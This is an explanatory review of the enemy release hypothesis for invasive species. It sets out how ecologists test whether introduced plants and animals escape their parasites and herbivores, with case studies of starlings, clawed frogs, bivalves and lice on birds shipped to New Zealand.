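# Do invasive species succeed because they escape their natural enemies? The evidence from native and introduced ranges

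## What enemy release claims and how it can be tested

People have long carried plants and animals around the world, some on purpose as crops, garden plants or game, and others by accident in cargo, soil or ships' ballast. Ecologists call these introduced species. A species' native range is where it lived before, and its introduced range is where people brought it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Plant–Insect Interactions in Biological Invasions*, cite a database of 16,926 established introduced species and a yearly rate of new arrivals that has risen for two centuries. Introduced plants make up at least a tenth of the flora in most countries, and almost half of it in New Zealand, according to *Phytophagous Insects on Native and Non-Native Host Plants* (2015).

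Most introduced species never spread far or do noticeable harm. Ecologists call the few that do "invasive". Some invasive species grow larger, breed faster or reach higher densities than they did in their native range, which is surprising because a species should be best suited to the place where it evolved. The best-known explanation is the enemy release hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, natural enemies (parasites, pathogens, herbivores and predators) held the species back in its native range, and it does better in the new range because many of them were not introduced with it.

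Invasive species are not consistently more abundant in their introduced ranges. *Similar factors underlie tree abundance in forests in native and alien ranges* (2019) found that only 6 of 24 invasive tree species were significantly more abundant in the introduced range, while 3 were more abundant in the native range. The other 15 showed no clear difference in local abundance for enemy release to explain.

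Introduced plants may also succeed because people moved many fast-growing species into disturbed ground, where fast growers do well whatever their origin. *Why are non-native plants successful?* (Blumenthal, Diez and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation using 69,441 vegetation plots across the United States. In roughly 80% of plots, introduced plants had "faster" leaves than their native neighbours, meaning leaves built for quick growth rather than durability. But leaf type did not account for their abundance. Compared with native species of similar leaf type, introduced plants were more abundant in plains and deserts and less abundant in forests. Being introduced therefore seems to affect a plant's abundance in some places, but data on plant cover and leaf traits cannot show whether a shortage of enemies is the reason. The reason matters to land managers, who would try to reduce disturbance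 if the problem were fast growth but might import an enemy if the problem were a lack of enemies.

### History of the idea

The Swiss botanist Albert Thellung wrote in 1915 that newly introduced plants usually spread because their natural competitors, and often certain enemies, are missing from the new region. Heger, Jeschke and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Description* (2024), a catalogue of the definitions that ecologists have used, know of no earlier mention. The English ecologist Charles Elton took up the idea in a 1958 book on invasions. But according to *Prey naïveté rather than enemy release*, a paper on an invasive spider, Elton also noted that a species that leaves its old enemies behind immediately meets potential new ones.

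Work on enemy release now usually cites a 2002 article by Ryan Keane and Michael Crawley, which covers only plants. They predicted that an introduced plant would experience "a decrease in regulation by herbivores and other natural enemies" and would become more widespread and abundant as a result. Regulation requires more than damage, since a caterpillar that chews a plant's leaves regulates the plant's population only if the chewing leads to fewer plants.

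Later authors extended the hypothesis to animals and loosened its wording. In a 2012 version, the absence of enemies was a cause of invasion success. Heger and Jeschke were both involved in that version, and in 2024 they and their colleagues replaced it with this: "A reduced pressure by enemies in the non-native range contributes to invasion success." They dropped "absence" because enemies are rarely absent. "Pressure" covers the number of enemy species, the number of individuals, and how much harm each does. They chose "contributes to" because it fits a controlled vocabulary that lets computers index hypotheses. But even a very small contribution would satisfy the new definition, so a test that only finds some benefit from losing enemies settles little. A more informative test would also measure how large that benefit is compared with other causes of invasion success.

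### The chain of claims

Heger (2022), in *What are ecological mechanisms?*, complained that the hypothesis in its general form is a black box, with missing enemies at one end and a successful invader at the other, and drew the steps between them as a causal diagram. With the assumption about the native range written in, the steps come to roughly this:

1. In the native range, enemies kept the species scarcer than it would otherwise have been.
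2. The species lost some of those enemies on the way to the introduced range.
3. Enemies already living in the introduced range did not make up for the loss.
4. Individuals therefore suffer less damage than individuals at home.
5. With less damage they perform better, which can mean faster growth, longer survival or more offspring.
6. Because individuals perform better, the population grows and spreads.

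The evidence that enemies limit species at home comes partly from biological control, the practice of importing an enemy from a pest's native range to suppress the pest. Some of these imports have worked very well, but Colautti, Ricciardi and colleagues (2004), in *Is invasion success explained by the enemy release hypothesis?*, report that between 40% and 80% of imported control agents fail to control their target. Even the successes are ambiguous evidence, because the control agent is itself an introduced species, perhaps free of its own enemies, and may do more damage in its new range than it did in its native one.

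Loss in transit is much easier to believe. A handful of founders cannot carry every parasite of the population they came from, and some ways of travelling leave parasites behind. Zebra mussels, for example, can travel as drifting larvae, which may lack the parasites of adult mussels. Many flukes need several host species in turn and die out where one of those hosts is missing. Colautti and colleagues conclude that every introduced species should lose enemies, including the many that stay rare and harmless. If so, a list of missing enemies cannot explain why one introduced species spreads across a continent while another barely survives. Researchers would have to show that the successful species lost more enemies, or lost ones that mattered more. In 2004 Colautti and colleagues could find no test of enemy release in harmless introduced species.

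Elton's worry about replacement was fair, and new enemies can arrive quickly. The fall armyworm, a moth whose caterpillars attack crops, reached Africa from the Americas. According to Li and colleagues, Withers and colleagues found that within three years of the invasion the moth carried both pathogens from its native range and others that had crossed over from African moths.

The last steps, from damage to performance to spread, need separate experiments, even though they seem obvious. Heger gives the example of a greenhouse study which shows that a plant grows faster when it loses less tissue. Testing whether faster growth helps the plant beat its competitors requires a different set-up. More seeds also don't guarantee more plants if competition for space already limits the population.

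A hypothesis with many steps can look well supported at each one and still fail for most species. Suppose that each of the six claims held for four in five introduced species, independently of the others. All six would then hold together for only about one species in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). This figure is only illustrative, because the claims are not really independent. A species that has lost its worst enemy, for example, is more likely to show less damage. According to Heger, most tests have looked only at whether enemies were lost, and their results mostly support the hypothesis, while the minority that looked at performance have tended to go against it. Brian and Catford (2023) similarly object in *A mechanistic framework of enemy release* that the usual framing of the hypothesis never explicitly ties evidence that enemies are missing to evidence that the species does better.

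*Enemy loss* is a fall in the number or frequency of enemies, or in the damage they do, after a species is introduced. *Enemy release* is enemy loss that makes the introduced population perform better. Many authors use "release" for both, but Colautti and colleagues objected to this and suggested "enemy reduction" for cases where nobody has measured the effect on the host (the plant or animal that the enemies attack).

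### Two comparisons

Testing whether an introduced species has fewer enemies requires a baseline. Researchers can compare the same species in its native and introduced ranges (a biogeographic comparison) or compare introduced species with native species that live alongside them (a community comparison).

The biogeographic comparison is the natural way to detect enemy loss because it compares the same species in different places. However, those places also differ in other ways, including climate, soil and competitors. The result also depends heavily on which part of the native range is used. Suppose a plant has 40 enemy species across its native continent, but only 15 near the port its seeds came from. If 10 of them occur in the introduced range, a comparison with the whole continent shows a loss of 30 species, while a comparison with the area near the port shows a loss of only 5. Colautti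 and colleagues therefore argue for comparing populations, using the one that supplied the founders where possible.

A community comparison looks at introduced and native species growing in the same place. Unlike the biogeographic comparison, it helps show whether the introduced species has an advantage over the natives it competes with. An introduced grass may have lost half its enemies and still be no better off than the native grass beside it, if the native never had many. But the comparison cannot show whether the introduced species lost enemies when it moved. If insects eat less of the introduced grass, it may have escaped its enemies, or its leaves may be tough and insects may have eaten little of it in its native range too. Researchers often compare close relatives, such as two species of the same genus, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

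The comparisons also tend to concern different enemies. A *specialist* attacks one or a few host species and a *generalist* attacks many. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* (2021) separates "biogeographical enemy release", an escape from the specialists of the native range, from "community enemy release", in which the generalists of the introduced range do less harm to the newcomer than to the natives. An introduced plant could easily have one without the other. The biotic resistance hypothesis makes the opposite prediction about generalists, that they should harm newcomers more than natives, because a newcomer has no history with these enemies and may have no defence against them.

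Ideally, researchers would make both comparisons for the same species. Colautti and colleagues found very few cases where researchers had done this, and thought it premature to explain away the disagreement between the two kinds of study until more had.

### Four things to measure

Whichever comparison they choose, researchers can measure enemy richness, prevalence, damage or performance.

Enemy richness is the number of enemy species recorded on a host. It takes the least work to measure, since the records often already exist in parasite catalogues and disease lists, and one person can cover hundreds of hosts. Using such records, Torchin and colleagues reported in 2003 that introduced animals carry about half as many parasite species as they do in their native ranges. Richness is also the least direct test of enemy release, because it counts a fungus that kills thousands of seedlings the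 same as a mite found once on a single leaf. A small founding group is most likely to leave behind the rare enemies, while the common ones usually do most of the harm, so richness can fall sharply even when the harm does not.

Prevalence, the share of individuals in a population that are infected, separates common enemies from rare ones. Measuring it requires examining an adequate sample of hosts from both the native and introduced ranges. Prevalence can rise even as richness falls, so a species that has lost nine of its ten parasites may be no healthier if the tenth now infects every individual.

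Damage, such as the percentage of leaf area eaten or the share of seeds destroyed, is a more direct measure of how enemies affect their host. But hosts differ in how well they tolerate damage. Some invasive plants lose a lot of tissue to herbivores and grow fast enough to replace it.

The hypothesis is about performance, which covers growth, survival, reproduction, abundance and population growth. Performance has many causes, so direct measurements of it are hard to interpret. Colautti and colleagues discuss an experiment on black cherry by Reinhart and colleagues, who grew seedlings in soil from the native and introduced ranges, with and without sterilising it first. Pathogens in the native soil killed crowded seedlings and those in the introduced soil did not, as enemy release predicts. But seedlings also grew more than twice as well in the introduced soil whether or not it was sterile,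 so something besides pathogens, probably the soil's chemistry or texture, caused the extra growth. A researcher who only weighed the seedlings might have attributed that growth to a lack of enemies.

Exclusion experiments address this problem by removing the enemies, with pesticide or a fence for example, and measuring how much the host gains. The most informative ones do this in both ranges. *Escape from natural enemies depends on the enemies, the invader, and competition* (2020) predicts that removal should help the species more at home, where enemies are supposed to suppress it, than in the introduced range. Relatively few studies have tested this. Li and colleagues cite one by Lucero and colleagues on cheatgrass, an Asian grass that has overrun much of the dry American West. Seed-eating rodents cut the number of seedlings that established by nearly 60% in western Asia but had no such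 effect in the Great Basin of the United States. Because rodents are generalists, the specialist version of the hypothesis does not cover this case of enemy release.

### Putting results on one scale

Studies of enemy release measure different things, such as chewing damage to leaves or the number of worms in crabs. To compare or average their results, researchers convert each one into an *effect size*, a number on a common scale. A *meta-analysis* statistically combines the effect sizes of many studies. The *log response ratio*, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of two groups' means, is often the most suitable effect size for enemy release.

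Suppose that insects eat 12% of a plant's leaf area in its native range and 3% in its introduced range. The log response ratio is ln(12/3) = ln 4 = 1.39. If damage were equal in both ranges, it would be ln 1 = 0, and if the percentages were reversed, it would be ln(3/12) = −1.39. Logarithms are used so that equal proportional rises and falls cancel out. A fourfold fall in one study and a fourfold rise in another average to zero, whereas the raw ratios, 4 and 0.25, average to 2.1, which would wrongly suggest that damage is usually higher in the native range. The sign depends on which range is in the numerator, and this varies between papers, so it needs to be checked in each one.

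The same calculation works for an exclusion experiment, using the ratio of performance without enemies to performance with them. In the cheatgrass case, a 60% loss to rodents means about 100 seedlings establish without rodents for every 40 with them. The log ratio is therefore ln(100/40) = 0.92 in the native range, compared with roughly 0 in the Great Basin, and the difference between the two values measures release.

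The log ratio doesn't show absolute amounts. A fall in leaf damage from 0.4% to 0.1% also gives 1.39, though so small a change would probably not affect the plant. The log ratio also can't be calculated when one of the means is zero, as when an introduced population has lost all its parasites.

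## Parasites of 26 introduced animal species

By the 1990s researchers had found that introduced birds, fishes and plant-eating insects tend to have fewer parasites than their relatives in their native ranges. In *Introduced species and their missing parasites*, Torchin, Lafferty and colleagues (2003) tested whether this holds for animals in general. They compared the parasites of 26 species, including molluscs, crustaceans, fishes, birds, mammals, amphibians and reptiles, in their native and introduced ranges.

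Torchin and his colleagues chose the 26 species at random, according to UC Santa Barbara, where he worked. Random selection stops researchers from favouring animals already known to have few parasites. But they can select only from species already examined for parasites in both ranges, which leaves out most introduced animals.

The parasite records came from existing surveys, mostly of parasitic worms. Such surveys are uneven, so it matters how their counts are combined. Suppose ten populations of a snail have been surveyed in its native range and two in its introduced range, and each population has five parasite species, though not always the same five. The combined list might then come to 20 species for the native range and 8 for the introduced range, making it look as if the snail had lost parasites. Torchin and colleagues avoided this problem by standardising the area that each count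 covered and averaging the counts instead of summing them. In the snail example, averaging gives five parasite species for both ranges.

The 26 species had fewer parasites on average in their introduced ranges than in their native ones. A native population had 16 parasite species on average. Fewer than 3 of those came with the animals to the introduced range, and the animals picked up about 4 new ones after they arrived. That makes about 7 species, or 44% of the original number, which is the source of the common statement that introduced animals have "half as many parasites". The new species replaced less than a third of the 13 or so that were lost, but they made up more than half of the parasite species in a typical introduced population.

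Summed prevalence, which measures the total burden of infection by adding up the prevalences of all the parasites in a population, also fell by more than half. If a fish population has four parasites and each infects 30% of the fish, the summed prevalence is 120% (it can exceed 100% because one fish can carry several parasites). If two of the four parasites are missing from the introduced range, the sum drops to 60%, although each remaining parasite still infects 30% of the fish. In the 26 species, too, the fall came mainly from missing parasite species, not from lower infection by those that remained. An introduced animal seems to get little relief from a parasite that was introduced with it, so any benefit depends on which parasites were left behind.

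### The black rat and the cane toad

Individual species differed widely from the average. The black rat kept 38% of its native parasites, about twice the usual share. Ships have repeatedly brought rats to the same ports, and each new shipment could introduce parasites that earlier ones had lacked. The later shipments probably mattered most, because a parasite can spread more easily among thousands of rats than among the first few.

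The cane toad, a large toad from Central and South America, appears to have lost much more. Parasitologists have recorded 59 species of parasitic worm from it in its native range and 16 in Australia, and most of those 16 came from Australian frogs. But both numbers are totals for whole regions, and such totals rise quickly as more places are included, which is the problem averaging was meant to remove. Counting all the toad's introduced regions together raises the total from 16 to 28.

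Regional totals also hide differences between toad populations within Australia. A lungworm from the native range reached Australia, where it slows the toads' growth and lowers their survival. It is common in areas that the toads colonised long ago but absent from the invasion front, where the toads are still spreading. Toads at the front suffer instead from a spinal arthritis caused by a soil bacterium. Australian toads have also escaped the external parasites of their native range, where the most heavily infested toads tend to be in poor condition. When Torchin's team was writing, nobody had established whether escaping these external parasites had made the Australian toads more numerous.

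### Unequal research effort

Parasitologists have studied many of these animals much more thoroughly in their native ranges. Colautti and colleagues report that of 26 randomly selected studies on the parasites of rats, mosquitofish and rabbits (unrelated to the 26 host species), only 5 dealt with introduced ranges. Any parasite that researchers overlook in the introduced range counts as lost, so unequal effort would produce an apparent loss even if every parasite had arrived with its host. The problem should be worst for recent invasions, which researchers have had the least time to study.

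Averaging only partly answers this objection, because it corrects for the larger number of populations surveyed in the native range but not for how closely researchers examined each one. If a parasite infects 2% of hosts, researchers have a 98% chance of finding it when they dissect 200 animals, but only a 33% chance when they dissect 20. If surveys in introduced ranges tend to be smaller, they will miss rare parasites, and averaging the results will not correct for that.

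The prevalence result is stronger evidence of a real loss because small surveys miss mainly rare parasites, which add very little to summed prevalence. A parasite that infects 30% of hosts will almost certainly turn up among 20 animals. Missing parasites that infect one host in fifty is therefore unlikely to explain a fall of more than half. The fall could still arise if researchers abroad had searched for fewer kinds of parasite, for instance by examining the gut but not the blood. An average over native populations also doesn't show what the founders' own population carried, and Colautti and colleagues doubted that it would be representative. On balance the loss looks real, but "half" is a rough figure.

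### Five mammals

In *Evidence for the Vacated Niche Hypothesis in Parasites of Invasive Mammals*, Schatz and Park (2025) repeated the comparison using the Global Mammal Parasite Database, a collection of published sampling records. Five mammal species had enough records from both ranges. For each species, they called a parasite "retained" if it appeared in both ranges, "lost" if it appeared only in the native range and "acquired" if it appeared only in the introduced range. They counted worms, arthropods such as ticks, bacteria, viruses and single-celled parasites.

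| Host | Native range | Introduced range | Parasites in native range | Retained | Lost | Acquired | Parasites in introduced range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | Europe | North America | 104 | 17 | 87 | 14 | 31 |
| Raccoon | North America | Asia | 126 | 7 | 119 | 11 | 18 |
| Chamois | Europe, Asia | Europe | 58 | 13 | 45 | 9 | 22 |
| Wild boar | Europe, Asia, Africa | North America | 76 | 9 | 67 | 7 | 16 |
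| Red fox | Europe, Asia, Africa | North America | 127 | 25 | 102 | 13 | 38 |

The average falls from 98 parasites to 25, a much steeper drop than in the 2003 study. The drop was significant in a paired test that accounted for how closely the five hosts are related (p = 0.026). But the counts are totals for whole ranges, so foxes spread across three continents will have a long list of parasites whatever foxes carry in North America.

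Schatz and Park checked whether the "lost" parasites were just less studied than the retained ones. Researchers had published about as much on both groups and examined about as many animals per study. That makes it less likely that the losses are just gaps in the records, though Schatz and Park accept that some "lost" parasites may have gone unnoticed in the introduced range. The acquired parasites were less well studied, so more of them probably remain undiscovered, and the true loads in the introduced ranges are probably higher than the table suggests. The choice of hosts biases the comparison in the opposite direction, because a mammal needed at least five retained and five acquired parasites to qualify, which excluded any that had lost nearly all of its parasites.

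The study mainly examined which parasites replace the missing ones. According to the vacated niche hypothesis, losing a parasite leaves an opening in the host that a similar parasite can fill, partly because close relatives compete most strongly for the same host. To test this, the study counted the taxonomic levels (genus, family, order and so on) between each host's lost parasites and their nearest relatives among the acquired ones. It compared the result with random pairs that included parasites found in the introduced range but not acquired by the host. For worms, arthropods, bacteria and viruses, the acquired parasites were generally more closely related to the lost ones than expected by chance. The single-celled parasites, for which there were few records, did not fit the pattern in this test.

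If introduced mammals tend to acquire relatives of the parasites they lost, their advantage may be temporary. It may also be smaller than the parasite count suggests, although related parasites can differ a lot in the harm they do. Replacement was incomplete, since the chamois lost all its parasitic worms and had acquired no others.

One would expect introduced populations to regain parasites over time. Schatz and Park found no sign of this, but with five hosts they could have detected only a very strong trend. In five introduced populations of the European green crab, parasite number did increase with time since introduction, which accounted for 83% of the variation. Neither sample is large enough to show how long the loss of parasites lasts.

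### A frog on four continents

The African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, allows a cleaner test. From the 1930s, laboratories around the world imported it for pregnancy testing and later for research, and frogs that escaped or were released founded wild populations in Europe and in North and South America. Researchers dissected 172 frogs from 27 sites in southern Africa and 43 frogs from 6 sites in western France, searching the skin, eyes, lungs, gut, bladder and other organs for multicellular parasites. They added published surveys from California, Chile and Portugal, for a total of 20 introduced sites.

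The frogs had 21 parasite species in their native range. Only 3 of these were found in any introduced population, along with 7 species that the frogs had acquired locally. Sites in the native range averaged 4.7 parasite species, compared with 1.4 in the introduced range. Summed prevalence was 254% in the native range and 49% in the introduced range.

Unequal sampling effort cannot explain this result, because the native surveys covered about 6 frogs per site and the introduced ones about 27. If anything, the researchers were more likely to miss parasites in Africa, which would make the loss look smaller than it was. They also found no significant correlation between the number of frogs examined at a site and the number of parasite species found there.

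The three parasites that travelled were mostly those common in the native range. Among parasites identified well enough to compare, those that reached an introduced range occurred at a median of 93% of native sites, compared with 17% for those that did not reach one. Torchin and colleagues had seen a similar tendency for common parasites to travel. A long list of parasites missing from an introduced range can therefore consist largely of species that most native populations never had.

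A tapeworm that survived the frog's introduction to France infected 63% of frogs at the sites where it occurred, close to the 65% average in southern Africa. But another survivor, a flatworm that lives in the frog's bladder, infected only 19%, against 56% in southern Africa. So, unlike the general pattern in the 26 animals, some of this species' relief from parasites came from lower infection by a parasite introduced with it.

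The finding hardest to reconcile with enemy release is that parasite numbers varied widely within Africa. Native populations ranged from no parasite species, in a swimming pool, to 11, in dams on an undisturbed mountain stream. All seven native sites with fewer than four species were in new or recently disturbed habitats, such as garden ponds and drainage channels, and the poorest parasite communities there closely resembled those in France. Clawed frogs quickly colonise new water and seem to lose parasites when they do, whether in Africa or on another continent. Years in laboratory tanks probably removed others. A comparison between continents attributes the whole loss to the introduction, but some of it would have happened to frogs that moved to a new pond a few kilometres away.

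### Two freshwater bivalves, and some exceptions

Deng, Riccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Enemy release*, compared two bivalves from China with their introduced populations in Europe. They adjusted the number of parasite types in each population for the number of animals examined, which directly corrects for the uneven sampling that averaging leaves. For the Chinese pond mussel, *Sinanodonta woodiana*, the adjusted number was 2.1 times as high in China as in Europe, close to the ratio of 16 to 7 for the 26 animal species. Summed prevalence was 3 times as high. These figures come from 81 mussels in three Chinese populations and 210 in six European ones, so here too the introduced range was studied more.

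A sample of 418 Asian clams (*Corbicula fluminea*) from seven European populations contained no parasites. If 1% of the clams in these populations had been infected, the chance of finding none in the sample would have been below 2%. The loss was small, however, because Chinese populations averaged only 1.3 parasite types, with a summed prevalence of 27.5%.

Taskinen, who also worked on the China comparison, studied native and invasive bivalves living together in eight northern European waters. The natives had on average 2.3 times as many parasite species as the invaders. The Asian clam was again free of parasites, but the Chinese pond mussel carried relatively many, even though it has lost about half its parasite types since leaving China.

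A few introduced animals show no clear loss of parasites. *Do invasive bullfrogs in Victoria, British Columbia, Canada show evidence of parasite release?* compared 50 bullfrogs from five introduced sites with 26 from native sites. The introduced frogs had many parasite species and high levels of infection by some that are known to harm their hosts. They had fewer cysts of a kidney fluke than native frogs at four of the five sites, but unusually many at the fifth. Sampling only the first four sites might have suggested a partial escape.

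*Longitudinal study of a rodent invasion reveals shifts in host pathogen interactions* found that bank voles in Ireland carry fewer kinds of bacteria than they do in their native range, and fewer kinds of pathogen overall than the native wood mouse. But one family of single-celled parasites, the Sarcocystidae, infects a larger share of the voles than of the mice.

### Whether the hosts did better

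The comparison of 26 species counted parasites but did not measure how well their hosts performed. Torchin and colleagues argued that an animal with few parasites can increase in number and become a pest. Some of them had already studied this in the green crab, but the parasite counts could not show that the other species had benefited. The later studies of mammals, frogs and bivalves have the same limitation.

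The benefit depends on how many parasites of each kind a host carries and how much harm each one does. A simple formula for it is

R = Σ(Mₙ × Vₙ) − Σ(Mᵢ × Vᵢ)

where R is the release, M is the average number of a given parasite per host and V is the harm that each of those parasites does. The first sum covers every parasite species in the native range (n) and the second every parasite species in the introduced range (i). A count of parasite species gives only the number of terms in each sum.

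The same drop in the number of parasite species can go with very different reductions in harm. Suppose a host has the average figures from 2003, with 16 parasite species in its native range and 7 in its introduced range, of which 3 came with it and 4 are new. One of the native parasites does 10 units of harm, and the other 15 do 0.2 units each, for a total of 13. The 4 new parasites also do 0.2 units each. If the dangerous parasite is among the 3 that came with the host, the total in the introduced range is 11.2 units, and the host has escaped only 14% of the harm. If the dangerous parasite stayed behind, the total is 1.4 units, and the host has escaped 89%.

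As of 2004, no study had measured every term in this formula. Schatz and Park cite earlier work in which species of hoofed mammals with more kinds of parasite had higher death rates. That is suggestive, but it compares different species, and they consider it an open question whether having fewer parasites helped their five mammals to invade. Answering it would take records of survival and reproduction in the introduced populations. The clawed frog may have gained very little from losing parasites, since most of them do it little harm even in Africa.

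## How parasites are lost and miscounted in introduced birds

The European starling seems at first to have lost most of its parasitic worms when it was introduced to North America. People released about 100 starlings there in 1890 and 1891, and within a century the population had grown to roughly 200 million, according to *Recent beak evolution in North American starlings after invasion*. *Helminth parasites of the European starling (Sturnus vulgaris)* (Valente, Ibañez and colleagues, 2014) gives totals from published checklists: 79 worm species in Eurasian starlings and 35 in North American ones, a fall of 56%.

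Colautti, Muirhead and colleagues (2005) argued in *Realized vs apparent reduction in enemies of the European starling* that this comparison overstates the loss, because the founders were a small and probably unrepresentative sample of Eurasia's starlings. When they corrected for this, they found no evidence that the number of worm species had fallen.

### From a continent to a flock

The list of 79 worm species covers all of Eurasia, so it probably includes many that never lived where the founding birds came from. Such lists depend heavily on the size of the area they cover. In their 2004 review, Colautti and colleagues cite plant studies which concluded that the size of a host's range predicts its number of enemies better than whether the host is native or introduced.

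A founding flock will also lack some of the parasites in its own region, especially the rare ones. Suppose a bird has 40 worm species across its native continent, 15 of them in the region that the founders came from, and researchers find 14 in the introduced range. The bird has lost 26 of 40 species (65%) compared with the continent, but 1 of 15 (7%) compared with the source region. Now suppose that 10 of those 15 worms are common and that each of the other 5 infects 1% of birds. A flock of 100 will almost certainly carry the common worms, but it has a 37% chance of lacking any particular rare one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). On average it will carry about 13 species. The introduced birds then have one more worm species than their founders probably brought, so they show no net loss beyond what the founders left behind.

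It's less clear that the second correction removes an error, because birds that leave two rare worms behind really have lost them. In the master's thesis *Propagule pressure*, Colautti (2003) treated both reductions as only "apparent", because an individual bird may carry as many parasites as before in either case. The 2004 review more cautiously treated the first reduction as having no effect on the host and the second as having an uncertain effect, since a small founding group tends to lose only rare enemies. That position seems better, though a worm that infects 1% of birds was unlikely to be holding the population back.

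The thesis includes a diagram, with invented numbers, of a host that has 30 enemy species across its native range. Only 15 of them live in the source region, and the founders carry 10 of those. Two are lost because of how the hosts travel, two die on the journey and two fail to establish, which leaves 4. Of the 26 missing enemies, 15 were never in the source region.

The 2005 result doesn't prove that richness did not fall, and the number of worm species can stay the same while the species themselves change, as may have happened in starlings. Valente and colleagues give a total of only 11 North American species that also occur on the Eurasian list, though their figures for each group of worms add up to 13. At least 22 of the 35 North American species are therefore worms that starlings picked up in America or that parasitologists have not recorded from starlings in Eurasia.

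The North American total also covers a continent, so it needs to be compared with a European list from a similarly large area. Comparing it with the worms of one small European region would create the opposite error, because the American list would include parasites that starlings acquired in many different places.

The mismatch in sampling can be extreme, as in Argentina, where birdwatchers first recorded starlings in 1987. Valente and colleagues dissected 76 starlings from one locality near Buenos Aires and found six worm species. They contrasted this with the 79 from Eurasia and described the difference as a great loss, but a sample from one locality could never have produced a list of 79. The percentage of birds infected is better evidence because it doesn't grow as researchers visit more places. About 53% of the Argentine birds had at least one worm, compared with 90% in a North American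 survey and 97% in a survey of birds from Belgium and North Africa. Argentine starlings therefore probably do have fewer worms, although a single site may not represent the country.

### Lice on birds shipped to New Zealand

Even after the lists are corrected, introduced birds are missing some of their parasites. Some parasites fail to travel and others die out after they arrive, but researchers can rarely tell which happened because nobody examined the founding birds. MacLeod, Paterson and colleagues (2010), in *Parasites lost*, addressed this problem by studying the chewing lice of birds introduced to New Zealand, where historical records show how many birds of most species people released. Lice are also convenient to study because they live on the outside of the bird, where researchers are less likely to overlook them, and pass directly from one bird to another.

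They distinguished three ways a louse species could fail to establish in New Zealand. It "missed the boat" if none of the founding birds carried it. It "sank with the boat" if it arrived but all its host species died out there. It was "lost overboard" if it arrived but died out even though at least one host species survived.

MacLeod and colleagues estimated how many louse species "missed the boat", meaning that none of the founding birds carried them. They used the notebooks of Richard Meinertzhagen, a British collector who had recorded the lice on 2,741 birds of 45 species that people had already released in New Zealand or later tried to establish there. For each bird species, they used a computer to draw at random as many of Meinertzhagen's specimens as there had been founders, check which lice were on them, and repeat the process 1,000 times. If a louse species was absent from 120 of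 the 1,000 simulated flocks, its estimated chance of missing the boat was 12%. They then compiled a list of the lice known from introduced birds in New Zealand, using museum collections, published records and 404 birds they sampled themselves.

One version of the analysis used specimens from anywhere in the birds' range outside New Zealand, and the other used only those from the United Kingdom and Ireland, where most of the founders came from.

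| Fate of the louse species | Worldwide specimens (109 louse species) | UK and Irish specimens (64 louse species) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the boat | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Sank with the boat | 37.7% | 30.9% |
| Lost overboard | 20.3% | 26.5% |
| Established in New Zealand | 30.3% | 37.5% |

Few lice were absent from the birds shipped to New Zealand, and most of the failures happened after arrival. The largest group died out with their hosts. Those losses have nothing to do with enemy release, because a bird that died out gained nothing from the death of its lice, so only the lice of birds that established are relevant. Among those, about 42% of species are missing from New Zealand, well below the 62% to 70% for all the lice. With the UK and Irish specimens, the share of these lice that were absent from the shipped birds falls to 0.1%.

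The sizes of the founding flocks help explain why. People released 701 starlings in New Zealand, and the chance that all of them would lack a louse found on 1% of starlings is below one in a thousand. A very small flock may well arrive without some of its parasites, but such flocks usually failed to establish. Of the 12 species with fewer than ten founders, only the peafowl succeeded.

The choice of source region made little difference for lice, though it mattered a lot for the starling's worms. Among birds that established, the loss was 43% with the worldwide specimens and 41% with the UK and Irish ones. The two sets also cover different numbers of bird species (45 and 31), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of region. One likely reason region matters less for lice is that they live on the bird itself and can survive almost anywhere it does, whereas many worms also depend on local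 snails or insects.

### Why lice died out after arrival

A parasite persists only if it reaches new hosts at least as fast as its old ones die. This is difficult when a few hundred birds have scattered across a new country and seldom meet, except as parents and chicks. MacLeod and colleagues compared statistical models of which lice survived, and all the best models included measures of how easily a louse could spread between birds. Lice were more likely to survive on large birds, which tend to live longer and so have more time to pass lice on. In the UK and Irish data, they were also more likely to survive when people had released more birds. The estimated number of founding lice, and how unevenly they were spread among the birds, had no clear effect.

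The more mobile of the two main groups of lice survived less often, even though it should find new hosts more easily. MacLeod and colleagues suggest that when birds are scarce, a louse that leaves its host is more likely to die than to find another. Other differences between the two groups could also explain this.

The estimate for lice lost overboard is less certain than the others because the researchers obtained it by subtraction, so it includes lice that died on the ship and any that live undetected in New Zealand. If the people who caught the birds picked healthy ones with few parasites, more lice missed the boat than the simulation indicates. Meinertzhagen's records are also a questionable source, since later ornithologists showed that some of his bird specimens were fraudulent. But those frauds mainly involved rare birds far outside their usual range, whereas this study used fairly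 common species and broad regions. The researchers could also check many of the lice against his slides.

### Worms that need another host

Torchin and colleagues note that a parasite can also be lost because other hosts it needs are absent. The New Zealand study could not detect this cause because it examined lice, which need only a bird. Many of the starling's worms spend their early life in a snail, an insect or a woodlouse, and reach the starling when it eats that animal.

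The two most common worms in the Argentine starlings, a roundworm and a thorny-headed worm, each infected 32% of the birds. Both develop in woodlice. Woodlice are abundant around Buenos Aires and starling chicks eat them, so both worms could complete their life cycles there. Flukes, which start life in snails, seem to have fared worse. Only 2 of the 27 fluke species on the Eurasian list are also on the North American one, compared with 7 of the 29 roundworm species, some of which need no second host.

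We would expect this pattern if flukes had arrived in America and found no suitable snails. But flukes that depend on particular snails may also be patchily distributed within Eurasia, which would make them more likely to have been absent from the founders' region. Range-wide lists can't separate these explanations. Tapeworms complicate the matter further, because 3 of the 12 Eurasian species are on the American list even though tapeworms also need another host.

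### Which surveys the error affects

Surveys that compare one total for the whole native range with another for the introduced range are the most likely to overstate parasite loss. They include the comparison of five mammals by Schatz and Park, the regional totals for the cane toad, and the broadest plant survey that Torchin and Mitchell (2004) describe, which covers 473 European species introduced to the United States. Judging by the starling and the New Zealand lice, the size of the overstatement probably depends on the parasite. It could be large for worms with local second hosts and small for parasites that live entirely on the animal.

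Torchin and colleagues' comparison of 26 animal species is less exposed to this problem because it averaged counts from separate populations. The founders may not have come from average populations, but such errors should partly cancel out across 26 species unless founders tend to come from populations with few parasites. That is possible, since the clawed frog has few parasites in disturbed African ponds. The real source can also be hard to trace. According to the 2004 review by Colautti and colleagues, most aquatic species introduced to the North American Great Lakes probably came from populations that had already invaded north-western Europe, so the relevant native population is the one that supplied Europe.

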